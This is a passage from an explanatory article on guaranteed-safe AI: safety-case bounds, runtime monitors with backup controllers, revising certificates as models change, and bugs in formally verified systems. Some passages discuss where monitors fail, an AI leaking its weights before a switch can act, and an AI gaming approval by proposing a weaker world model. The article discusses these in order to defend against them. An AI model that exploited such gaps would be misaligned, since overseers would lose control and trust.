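The possible Predictors at the start of training are grouped by how far they are from the correct posterior, and R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is simple arithmetic once C exists, so the strength of the guarantee depends on whether both numbers are small.

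Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users to allow such harm. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The example's result depends heavily on that assumption, however, because a single misconception that caused all 10,000 errors could have a probability of 0.01. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

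The definition of "dangerous" is also restricted, because it measures added risk by the correct posterior rather than the true theory. If the weld is cracked, a Predictor that honestly reports 0.0087 doesn't count as dangerous for allowing an action with a 0.6 chance of bursting the pipe. The safety case leaves open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect such hazards. It also excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which was the main concern of the 2024 bounds.

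The published work is still mostly theory. The safety case states what the step that labels claims and facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it and leaves its empirical validation to future work. LawZero's research page lists an experiment in which existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence at which researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This bears on whether a model might notice that it is in training, but it doesn't test a harm estimate. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

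## Checking a robot's world model against what happens

The drone's simulated flights could not reveal an error in the planner's equations. Engineers have to measure the real system to find such errors. They can do this in trials before deployment, and during operation with a runtime monitor, a program that compares observations with the world model. If the two disagree, a simpler, more trusted backup controller can take over.

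*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive the monitor from the model and its proof. If the observations pass the monitor's check, the proof applies to what has just happened. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turned such monitors into machine code in *VeriPhy* and ran them on a small wheeled robot.

### A robot in a corridor

The robot's model has three variables: the distance d to the obstacle ahead, the speed v and the time t since the last decision. The robot makes a decision at least every ε seconds and never drives faster than V. If d is at least εV, it may choose any speed from 0 to V. Otherwise it must stop. Between decisions, the model is:

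d′ = −v,  t′ = 1,  t ≤ ε

The specification is that d never falls below 0. The proof is that the robot drives only when d is at least εV, and it covers at most εV before its next decision. If it stops instead, d stays the same.

The real robot had a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and took up to 0.22 seconds per decision, so it could drive only if the distance was at least 5.5 cm. The robot stops instantly in the model, but the real one rolled about 2.5 cm further, so Bohrer and colleagues built this margin into the distance reading.

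### From the proof to a monitor

A monitor could simply raise an alarm when d falls below 0, but by then the robot has hit something. Mitsch and Platzer instead compare each observation with the previous one and ask whether any run of the model leads from one to the other. With a plus sign for the new values, the question is whether this formula holds:

⟨controller; physics⟩ (d = d⁺ and v = v⁺ and t = t⁺)

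The angle brackets mean "some run ends with", whereas the square brackets in the ACAS X theorem meant "every run ends with". A robot can't evaluate this formula quickly, because it contains open choices and a differential equation. So a theorem prover tries to prove it in advance. The attempt can't succeed, since many pairs of observations don't fit the model, but it simplifies the formula. The prover replaces each choice with the conditions on it and the equation with its solution. What remains unproved is ordinary arithmetic, and that becomes the monitor:

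- either d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V, or v⁺ = 0;
- d⁺ = d − v⁺t⁺;
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

If the measurements satisfy these conditions, the proof for that step is complete. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which works with the RSS driving rules, describes the new state as inheriting the safety proof. If the robot starts in a state the model allows and every later pair of observations satisfies the conditions, its current state is safe.

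Checking the conditions takes time proportional to their length, which varies a lot. In the shorter conference version, *ModelPlex* (2014), a monitor for the decisions of an obstacle-avoiding robot had 121 operators, while one for a car that adapts to speed limits had 19,850. Both monitors were generated from existing models, and neither ran on a robot or car. The 2016 method produces simpler monitors and proves them correct as it builds them.

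The condition on the robot's speed can stop a bad command before it reaches the motors, but the condition on the distance can't be checked until the next measurement, which may come after a collision. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor. Before each command, it checks whether the robot would stay safe until the next decision even if the physics differed from the model by some bounded amount. For example, if the wheels might turn 10 per cent too fast, the robot could cover 6.05 cm at full speed, so the monitor would require that much room instead of 5.5 cm. If the deviation has no bound, no monitor can guarantee safety between measurements.

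### How strict should the comparison be?

The robot's laser sensor could be off by up to 3 cm either way, so a check for an exact match would fail almost every time. Engineers can add the sensor's error to the model, and the monitor then allows for it. The errors in two readings can add up to 6 cm.

Bohrer and colleagues chose a looser condition for the physics. Their proof doesn't need the exact distance, only the inequality

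d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺),

so their monitor checks this inequality and the time limit. Suppose the robot reads 20 cm and drives at full speed for 0.2 seconds. The model predicts 15 cm, and the inequality requires only 0.5 cm. The three versions would then judge possible readings as follows:

| Next reading | Exact comparison | Comparison with 6 cm tolerance | Bohrer and colleagues' inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
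| 15 cm | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 12 cm | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 7 cm | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 200 cm | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 0.3 cm | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The inequality gives few false alarms and lets the robot cope with things its model leaves out. The model has no moving obstacles, but an obstacle that creeps forward or backs away needn't trigger an alarm. But the monitor also accepts a jump from 20 cm to 200 cm, which probably means the sensor has missed the obstacle. The sensor detected obstacles only about 94 per cent of the time. If it misses one that is 5 cm away, the robot may drive another 5.5 cm.

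### The robot experiments

Bohrer and colleagues placed the robot, a GoPiGo3 built around a Raspberry Pi computer, 75 cm from an obstacle and had it drive straight at 10, 15, 20 or 25 cm per second. They tested it with stationary and moving obstacles and with two main controllers. One kept to the chosen speed while that was safe and then stopped. The other was deliberately faulty and accelerated to full speed near the obstacle.

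With the sound controller, the robot stopped about 3 cm from a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, and when the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it. With the faulty controller, the monitor rejected the command and the backup took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

The backup is the command to stop. It also takes over when the monitor's check is inconclusive. The program represents each number as a range between two whole numbers, so a comparison can come out as true, false or unknown, and it treats "unknown" as a failure. This keeps rounding errors from letting an unsafe command through.

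A failed physics check is more serious than a rejected command. The proof no longer covers the robot's behavior, so the program leaves its control loop and switches to unverified recovery code. Bohrer and colleagues tested this in simulation with large sensor errors and with obstacles that moved maliciously, and the monitor detected both. They report in the text that the backup kept the simulated robot safe, but according to a caption, the environment caused a collision in the same kind of run. The real robot's results are therefore better evidence that a monitor can catch a bad controller than that a backup can rescue a robot from a wrong model.

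Bohrer and colleagues also treat the small number of alarms as evidence for their model. This evidence is weak, because an inequality that accepts both 7 cm and 200 cm would rarely fail even if the model were poor. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a summary of the project, lists a 2019 follow-up on ground robots that follow waypoints and later work to make the method more robust.

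### What clean trials can support

Before deployment, engineers can run the system many times and count the trials in which it departs from the model. Suppose n independent trials produce no departures. If the true probability of a departure in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

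With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the departure rate is about 0.1 per cent. A fleet that makes 1,000 such runs a day could still average one departure a day. If one of the 3,000 trials shows a departure, the bound rises to about 0.16 per cent. Rarer events require many more trials. For the rate of one fatal accident per billion hours in the RSS example, the same rule requires about three billion hours without a fatal accident.

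The bound holds only for conditions like those of the trials. If the robot drives down the same corridor towards the same white wall 3,000 times, the result is weak evidence about glass doors, which may not reflect the laser. Repeating a trial under identical conditions also adds less evidence than the formula assumes, because whatever made the first run succeed will probably do so again. VeriPhy doesn't report how many runs the robot made, so readers can't calculate such a bound from its results.

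A departure doesn't cause an accident if the backup works. Engineers can test the backup separately by provoking departures, for instance by pushing an obstacle towards the robot. Thirty recoveries in thirty tests would support a backup failure rate of at most about 10 per cent. Together with the 3,000 trials, that would limit accidents caused by departures to about 0.01 per cent of runs, with at least 90 per cent confidence. This holds only if the provoked departures resemble the ones that happen in service.

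### Can the backup still recover?

Engineers used backup controllers long before guaranteed-safe AI. In the simplex design, an experimental controller runs the system, and a highly reliable one takes over if the experimental one misses a deadline or breaks its rules. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that ModelPlex monitors, unlike this design, are proved correct by a theorem prover and check the whole model, not only the controller. The earlier designs assumed that the physical system behaved as modelled.

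Proving that a large neural network will always steer safely may be impossible. The black-box version of simplex, which Nora Ammann describes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, avoids this problem by checking only whether a backup controller could still bring the system to safety. The main controller stays in charge as long as the next two steps keep the system in states from which the backup can recover. If the second step would leave those states, the backup takes over after the first step.

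Suppose a faster robot drives at 2 metres per second, makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 1 metre to stop. At 1.25 metres from a wall, one more step takes it to 1.05 metres, where the backup can still stop it in time. A second step would take it to 0.85 metres, which is too close. The backup therefore brakes at 1.05 metres, and the robot stops 5 cm from the wall. This doesn't require predicting what the main controller would have done for the rest of the journey.

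This makes the verifier's task much smaller, but the answer still depends on a world model. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.33 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second. The proof for the backup also has to cover every state in which the backup might take over.

### Dickson's objection and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson, quoted in Ammann's post, objects that proofs aren't guarantees about the world. He argues that the symbols in a proof are at best "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of reality. For example, the engineers of the Perseverance Mars lander had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain bugs, but no proof that the craft would land, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the program.

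To predict a particular case, a verifier also needs data on the starting conditions, and Dickson doubts that anyone can measure these in enough detail. The problem gets worse as the stakes rise, because a virus harms the human body and a false message affects people's minds, and both are far harder to model than a machine. If we can't expect a proof that a DNA synthesiser is safe or that a chatbot never misinforms, we have even less reason to expect a proof that we won't lose control of an advanced AI. AI systems might eventually help to write the models, but Dickson thinks this may require a superintelligent system, which would come too late.

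Ammann replies that complete measurements of initial conditions matter only for precise predictions, which a sound overapproximation doesn't require. The robot's proof supports this, since it needs only one distance, one speed and a clock, and it holds regardless of what the obstacle is made of or who put it there.

Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann answers that short periods can be enough if the system remains recoverable at the end of each one. The robot example also supports this, since each check covers at most 0.22 seconds but the theorem covers any number of checks. This works because each check leaves the robot in a state from which it can safely make the next decision.

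The gap between symbols and the world is a harder case. Ammann accepts that it exists and proposes runtime monitors as an extra layer of defence. Bohrer and colleagues' monitor narrows the gap by testing about five times a second whether the distance and timing still meet the proof's conditions. But their theorem assumes that the sensor readings are true, and it gives no guarantee after a violation. Ammann also suggests a monitor and a backup controller for the table-tennis robot. Mitsch and Platzer's argument implies that a monitor there could detect errors in the simulated bat but couldn't guarantee a safe recovery, because nobody has a certified bound on those errors.

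A critic who commented under Ammann's post, and who had been offered co-authorship of the position paper, called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". In VeriPhy, however, the monitor is part of the guarantee, which is that the robot is safe as long as the monitor reports no violation. The critic is still right to object, because a guarantee that can stop holding in the middle of a run is weaker than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

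Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. A monitor also helps, because it takes measurements from the actual machine. It can catch a defect that has begun to affect those measurements, but not a hidden backdoor that nobody has used yet.

The robot experiments don't help with the threats that are hardest to model. Ammann partly concedes this by leaving chatbots out. In a comment under the post, a co-author of the position paper also narrows the DNA problem by having a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences, so the proof need only show that the synthesiser makes nothing else. That proof doesn't require a model of the human body, but the board has to judge which sequences are safe without a proof.

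For anything broader, Ammann relies on AI systems helping experts write models much faster than they can today. This may happen, but a robot with three variables and textbook physics isn't evidence that it will. Judging by the robot example, Ammann has good answers about initial conditions and short periods and a partial answer about the gap between model and world, but hasn't resolved Dickson's doubt about the most serious threats.

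### Where a monitor fails

A monitor can compare only what the model contains and the sensors measure. The robot's laser covered an angle of 25 degrees, so a person stepping in from the side would not change the reading until they entered the beam. Mitsch and Platzer prove that their monitors remain valid when quantities irrelevant to the model change, such as the temperature of the water in a tank. But engineers decide what is irrelevant when they write the model, and if they are wrong, the monitor won't detect the mistake. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems in which some variables can't be observed directly. Such a monitor detects a violation through its physical effects, so it helps only if those effects appear before the harm.

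Harm can also happen too quickly for the switch to prevent it. If someone throws a box towards the robot at 2 metres per second while the robot drives at full speed, the gap closes by almost 50 cm between readings, so a box measured at 40 cm away can hit the robot before the next reading. A shorter cycle would help the robot, but some outputs of an AI system do damage immediately. For example, once a system has sent out a secret key or a copy of its own weights, replacing its controller won't recover them.

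Finally, a backup needs a safe state to put the system in. The proof for the corridor robot works because stopping is always allowed and an obstacle that stands still can't hit a stopped robot. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a tank that is still filling may overflow if its pump shuts down. Electrical grids are among the uses Ammann favours, but cutting the power to a city is itself a disaster. A grid's backup therefore has to be a controller that can keep the grid running, and engineers need a proof for that controller that still holds under the conditions that made the main model fail.

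## Keeping a robot's safety proof valid when its model changes

A monitor can detect when a robot's behavior doesn't match its model, and a backup controller can stop the robot, but somebody then has to correct the model. Engineers may also update the model with new data when no mismatch has been found. In both cases, the existing certificate covers only the old model, and the engineers need to know whether it also holds for the new one.

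### Smaller sets and sets that move

Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its specification under every model in a set 𝒫. If new data lead to a revised set 𝒫′ within 𝒫, the proof still holds for every model in 𝒫′ and does not need to be redone. The proof gives no assurance for models outside 𝒫.

In the example of the two-leg drone mission, each leg had a success probability between 0.85 and 0.95, which guaranteed a mission success probability of at least 0.85² = 0.7225. If more flights narrow the interval to between 0.87 and 0.93, the old bound still holds, and recalculating raises it to 0.7569. If the data instead move the interval to between 0.80 and 0.86, the worst case is 0.64 and the certificate for 0.7225 is void, even though the new interval overlaps the original one.

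A new interval can extend beyond the old one without lowering the bound. If the new interval is 0.86 to 0.97, the worst case is 0.7396, so the claim of 0.7225 is still true. The subset rule can't show this, but it follows from the fact that a higher chance of completing a leg never makes the mission less likely to succeed. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* requires a similar argument for its train controllers. Tighter bounds on the unknown quantities may add states to the safe set but not remove any, so new knowledge never makes a train's current state unsafe.

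All of this assumes the policy stays the same. A planner that receives narrower intervals may choose a different route, which needs its own proof.

### Several models, each with a proof

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models. Each comes with a control program and a proof that the program is safe if that model is right. A learning agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each action, monitors check which candidates are consistent with what happened, and the agent discards the others.

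Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second and has three models of its brakes, which say they could slow it by 1.5, 2 or 2.5 m/s². If we ignore reaction time, it needs 1.33, 1 or 0.8 metres to stop. At first it must keep at least 1.33 metres from any wall, because any of the three models could be right. If a test shows that it brakes at 2 m/s², it discards the other two models and 1 metre is enough.

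Fulton and Platzer prove that the system is always safe if one of the original candidates is accurate. Observations never contradict an accurate model, so it stays on the list, and the system can take only actions that are safe under it. They also describe a version that looks for actions that would distinguish the candidates, such as a brief test of the brakes, but takes them only if they are safe under every candidate.

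The candidates can come from what Fulton and Platzer call verification-preserving model updates. Such an update takes a model and its proof script and produces a new model with a new proof. For example, one update adds a disturbance to the equations, makes the controller more cautious to allow for it, and changes the proof to match. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle, and makes the robot stay clear of the whole circle. A third builds the equations, controller and proof from recorded data. These updates take a lot of computation, so they are easiest to apply before deployment, and the agent then only has to discard candidates.

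In a simulated test of cruise control, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration relative to the car in front. The factor varied between episodes but not within them. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while an earlier method by the same researchers had 204. The new method also earned more reward. In a second test, a car had to cross a junction and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into the road. The method restored its full list of candidates when the car moved from the junction task to the pedestrian task.

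Both tests assume, as the theorem does, that the true model is on the list. They also depend on monitors that Fulton and Platzer translated into Python by hand, and a translation error could have meant that the proofs didn't apply to the monitors used in the tests.

If spilled oil reduced the robot's braking to 1 m/s², it would need 2 metres to stop, and a braking test would eliminate all three candidate models. With no models left, the published algorithm would allow every action, which is another vacuous pass. A real system should switch to its backup controller instead. Wet floors can cause trouble even if the list includes a model for them, because a robot that discarded the 1.5 m/s² model on a dry floor can't use it again unless something restores the list.

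### Intervals that can widen again

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that learns an interval for each transition probability and revises it as data arrive, so no model is ruled out permanently. An operator can stop the learning at any time and compute the policy with the best worst-case performance under the current intervals.

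Each interval has a lower and an upper strength, which are numbers of imaginary past trials. If an outcome occurs k times in N new trials, each end of its interval moves to

(n × old end + k) / (n + N),

where n is one of the two strengths. As long as the data agree with the intervals, n is the upper strength, so the old interval keeps much of its weight. If any outcome is rarer than its interval allows, the rule uses the lower strength for the lower ends. If any outcome is more common than its interval allows, it does the same for the upper ends.

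Suppose a drone can complete a leg on time, complete it late or fail. The probability interval for arriving on time is 0.70 to 0.90, and the interval for each of the other two outcomes is 0.05 to 0.25. The strengths are 5 and 50. If 16 of 20 new flights are on time, 2 are late and 2 fail, the on-time interval narrows to 0.73 to 0.87. If instead 10 are on time, 5 are late and 5 fail, the on-time interval becomes 0.54 to 0.79. This is wider than the original interval, and any certificate that relied on the original must be recalculated.

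The new interval may still exclude the true probability, especially if there are only two outcomes. Suppose the intervals are 0.85 to 0.95 for success and 0.05 to 0.15 for failure. If the observed success rate is below its interval, the failure rate must be above its own, so the rule uses the lower strength for both ends. After 14 successes in 20 flights, the success interval becomes 0.73 to 0.75, which excludes the true probability if that is now 0.70. The intervals converge to the true probabilities if the environment stays fixed, but they have no stated confidence level at any given moment.

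Suilen and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, running each 100 times. In all six tasks, it was the first method to find the best policy. Its predictions of a policy's performance were usually too low, which is the safe direction, whereas single estimates without intervals were more often too high.

They also changed the environment during learning. In a chain of 30 states, one action moved the agent forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sent it back to the start. A second action had these probabilities reversed. The team swapped the two actions' probabilities after between 100 and 100,000 runs. Only the method with revisable intervals found the best policy both before and after the swap. It adapted faster when the team capped the strengths, because the cap kept a long record from outweighing new data.

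The team left intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality out of this test because the guarantee on those intervals no longer holds once the distribution changes. Engineers must therefore choose between intervals that have a stated confidence in a fixed environment and intervals that adapt to changes but have no stated confidence.

### Spending an error budget

Repeated checks reduce overall statistical confidence even if the environment never changes. If each revision relies on new data and has a 0.01 chance of producing a wrong model, the chance that at least one of twenty revisions was wrong may be as high as 0.20. Similarly, if engineers recheck a drone after each of twenty batches of flights and stop as soon as it passes, an unsafe drone has up to twenty chances to pass by luck.

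The remedy is to set the total chance of error in advance and divide it among the revisions. With a total of 0.01 and ten planned revisions, each gets 0.001. If the number of revisions is unknown, revision k can get 0.01/(k(k + 1)). The first two shares are then 0.005 and about 0.0017, and the sum of all shares never exceeds 0.01.

Smaller shares require more samples to get an interval of the same width. By Hoeffding's inequality, the tenth revision under this scheme needs about 1.9 times as many samples as a single check at 0.01, and the hundredth needs 2.7 times as many. Halving the share each time would also keep the total within 0.01, but the hundredth revision would need 14 times as many samples as the single check.

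Each share must also cover all the intervals in the revised model. The formula printed by Suilen and colleagues divides the interval's width by the number of possible transitions, when it should divide the chance of error. Suppose there are ten transitions, 1,000 samples for each and a total chance of error of 0.01. Dividing the chance of error gives a margin of 0.062 on each side of the estimate, but dividing the width gives 0.005, which is far too narrow to support the guarantee.

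In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, a program manages a failure budget while the system runs. The budget starts at the total probability of failure allowed, such as one in a million. Whenever the program uses noisy measurements to tighten a bound, it subtracts the chance that the new bound is wrong. If too little of the budget remains, it skips the update and keeps the old bound.

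For example, suppose a train's acceleration measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the program averages 25 measurements from the same place. A bound with a 10⁻⁷ chance of being wrong needs a margin of 0.104 m/s². Reducing that chance to 10⁻⁸ increases the margin only to 0.112 m/s². If the total chance of error may be at most 10⁻⁶, the program can therefore make ten updates at 10⁻⁷ each or a hundred at 10⁻⁸ each.

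A learned policy may decide when to use the budget and how much weight to give each measurement, but it has no access to the measured values. Otherwise it could take many measurements and use only the most favourable ones. The program also never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle, because its value may have influenced where the train went next.

### Certificates that expire

A measurement can also go out of date while the system runs. In another of the framework's train examples, the slope of the track is unknown, but its effect on the train's acceleration can change only by a limited amount per metre. A measurement at one point therefore gives a bound that loosens as the train moves on. Suppose the slope adds at most 0.05 m/s² at the point of measurement, and this can change by at most 0.001 m/s² per metre. At 20 metres per second, the bound loosens by 0.02 m/s² every second and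 reaches 0.25 m/s² after ten seconds. If that is the known limit for the whole line, the train must then brake as early as it would have without the measurement.

This kind of expiry causes little disruption because the proof can fall back on a worst-case bound. Other certificates need an end date, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to deploy systems for limited periods. For instance, a drone certificate based on summer flights should expire before winter. Some events should end a certificate early, such as a heavier parcel, a software change or an alarm from the monitor.

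Renewing the proof requires new evidence about its assumptions, because rerunning it on the same assumptions will always succeed, however much the weather has changed. If the new evidence is statistical, the renewal also needs a share of the error budget. If the renewal fails or comes too late, the backup controller has to take over.

### Redoing only what the change affects

Engineers can save work by recording which assumptions each proof uses. Suppose the drone's first leg follows a coast and its second a valley, and each leg has its own certificate that the drone will complete it safely with probability at least 0.85. If new data reduce the valley's bound to 0.80, the coastal certificate remains valid, and the bound for the whole mission becomes 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. But a heavier parcel would invalidate both certificates, because both depend on the drone's mass.

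In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) studied a simulated robot in a nine-room warehouse. For each leg between two rooms, one neural network controls the robot and another serves as the certificate. The certificate assigns a number to every position. This number is at most 1 at the start, tends to fall as the robot approaches its target, and is high wherever the robot would be unsafe. The chance that the number ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c.

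Suppose water spills in one room, and nobody knows how the robot will move there. If c is the lowest number the certificate assigns to any position in that room, and ρ was the guaranteed probability of success, the new guarantee is

ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/c),

provided c is at least 1. Otherwise no guarantee remains. In one of their examples, the guarantee falls from 0.88 to 0.70, which corresponds to a c of about 3.3. The robot enters the affected room with a probability of at most 0.30, and the formula counts every entry as a failure.

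If each leg has its own certificate, a planner can also look for a detour. In another example, the original route lost its guarantee completely, but a route through other rooms still had a guarantee of at least 0.33 without new training.

Lutz and colleagues tested 63 combinations of a route leg and a changed room. Their method took about a thousandth of the time needed to certify the system from scratch, which averaged 15 minutes. For complete routes, its average guarantee was 0.38, compared with 0.20 from scratch and 0.42 from a slower method that refined the old certificates. When the changed room was next to the destination, it fell further behind the slower method, with 0.24 against 0.40. These figures assume that the engineers know where the change is. If the water has also spread unnoticed into the next room, the new guarantee may be false.

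*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where new obstacles appear but the system moves as before. The method draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the policy and certificate unchanged outside it. Inside the box, it first recalculates only the last layer of the neural certificate. If this isn't enough, it also adjusts the policy, and as a last resort it retrains both. It then checks that the old and new certificates are compatible where the system enters and leaves the box.

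The repair succeeded for all five new obstacles in each of four simulated tasks, but reduced the reward by 16.2 per cent on average. Lv and colleagues report that it was 17.3 times faster than retraining the whole system, but retraining finished within its two-hour limit in only three cases, where the repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster. Repairs for the first obstacle took between 50 seconds and more than 15 minutes. Until the repair is complete, the system has no valid certificate for the new obstacle, so it needs a safe place to wait.

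Reusing a neural certificate without verifying it again gives much weaker evidence of safety. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) notes that some earlier work reused learned safety functions across robots this way, so the only evidence that they still worked came from experiments.

### Who approves a revision?

AI systems can increasingly repair proofs themselves. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) studied proofs that broke when someone reorganised the program they verified. A preset repair that changed a single name fixed 109 of the 139 broken proofs it could be applied to. It fixed 51 of 54 reference proofs but only 58 of 85 proofs written by three language models. These figures don't measure proof repair in general, since many repairs need new reasoning. *ExVerus* (2026) attempts harder repairs by giving a language model counterexamples,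 with up to ten rounds per proof.

An AI can do this work with little supervision, because a proof checker rejects a bad repair as long as the AI can't change the theorem. No checker can compare a proposed world model with the world, so other revisions need a person's approval:

| What the AI proposes | What a program can check | What a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| A new proof of the same theorem | The whole proof | Nothing further |
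| A narrower success interval for the drone | The calculation and the remaining error budget | That the test flights resemble those in service |
| A new equation for a drone with a heavy parcel | That the policy is safe under the equation | That the equation describes the drone |
| A lower target for the mission, 0.70 instead of 0.75 | That the policy meets the new target | That the extra risk is acceptable |

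The engineers responsible for the model should make the second and third decisions, and the owner or regulator who set the target should make the fourth. If a new model lacks variables that the specification uses, the owner or regulator also has to approve the translation between the model and the specification. Fulton and Platzer argue that engineers must be able to understand a model built from data, because otherwise they can't tell what its safety proof covers.

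Experts can in effect approve a whole family of small model revisions in advance, rather than approving each one separately. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, they write the equations, the assumptions and the permitted ways of updating a bound, and the learned policy can only choose among those updates.

Any revision outside that family should go back to the responsible person, and the AI that proposes a revision should not approve it. Otherwise, an AI trained to get its flight plans accepted could succeed by proposing a model with weaker gusts.

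## Where trust sits in verified software that still had bugs

A program can check a revised proof without anyone's approval, but people still have to trust the program, the model and the specification. These belong to the trusted base, the part of a guarantee that the proof doesn't check. Programmers have used machine-checked proofs in working software for years, and the bugs that remained show which parts of a trusted base fail in practice.

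### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Each has a machine-checked proof that its servers follow a protocol, the rules for keeping the copies consistent. The proved code uses the network and the disk through a thin layer of ordinary code called the shim. The proof assumes that the shim behaves in certain ways but doesn't check that it does.

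The team read the code and specifications, guessed what might go wrong and tested their guesses. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail partway. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Counterpart in guaranteed-safe AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shim | 11 | World model | Verdi assumed that a single read from the network returns a client's whole request |
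| Specification | 2 | Safety specification | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | Verifier | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

The shim is code rather than a model, but each of its bugs was a mismatch between what the proof assumed about the network, disk or memory and what the verified code actually got. Nine of the eleven bugs could make servers crash or hang.

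Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumes a reliable network, but the shim sent messages over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat them. In one test, a user set an entry to "NA" and then to "Request", and a second user who saw the request wrote a reply. The network then delivered the "NA" update again. A third user could read the reply but found "NA" where the request should have been, which Chapar is supposed to prevent. The developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties the proof assumes.

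IronFleet's servers ignored repeated requests, but the specification didn't require them to. Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A bank that relied on the proof alone might carry out the same transfer twice. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug. The other specification bug was an assertion in a Chapar test program that could never fail.

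One of the tool bugs made IronFleet's build tool pass every program, including programs that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started. The verifier then printed a line with an error count of zero, followed by a line reporting the crash, and the build tool read only the first line. Engineers can catch this bug by checking that the verifier rejects a false claim. Fonseca and colleagues put such checks into a testing toolkit, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

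### What the proofs did prevent

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocol code itself and found none. They found 12 protocol mistakes in a year of bug reports for four mature systems without proofs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But programmers often get such protocols wrong, so finding no protocol mistakes in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked.

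One crash did begin in code generated from proved code. When a Verdi server had missed more than 500,000 requests, another server tried to list them all and ran out of stack memory. The proof did not cover how much memory the code would need.

Proofs help partly because they add redundancy. Proved code can violate a proved property only if the code has a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching bug that hides it. The shim has no proof, so a single mistake there is enough to cause a violation.

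The study covers only three prototypes and leaves out faults in operating systems and hardware, so its finding that bugs cluster where proved code meets unproved code partly reflects where the team looked.

### The assumptions behind seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. It has about 10,000 lines of C code, and its proof has about 480,000 lines. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took eleven more.

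The proof shows that the C code does what the specification says. Further proofs show that a suitably configured kernel stops programs from altering or reading one another's data without permission. For some processors, automatic tools also check the compiled program, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

The project publishes what it takes for granted in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main assumptions are:

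- About 340 lines of assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware works to specification, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information can travel.

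The last assumption is false, as the seL4 team acknowledges. The model leaves out timing channels, through which a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long another program takes to run. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

For the C code, the prover helps keep the list complete. According to an answer in *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, the team writes down the kernel's entry points once by hand. Everything these entry points call must have a proof or an explicit assumption, or the whole proof fails. The prover can't do the same for hardware, because it works only on code. The list is short, but its items differ greatly in size, from 340 lines of assembly code, which an expert can review, to "the hardware works", which covers an entire processor.

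### Expert attacks on verified vehicles

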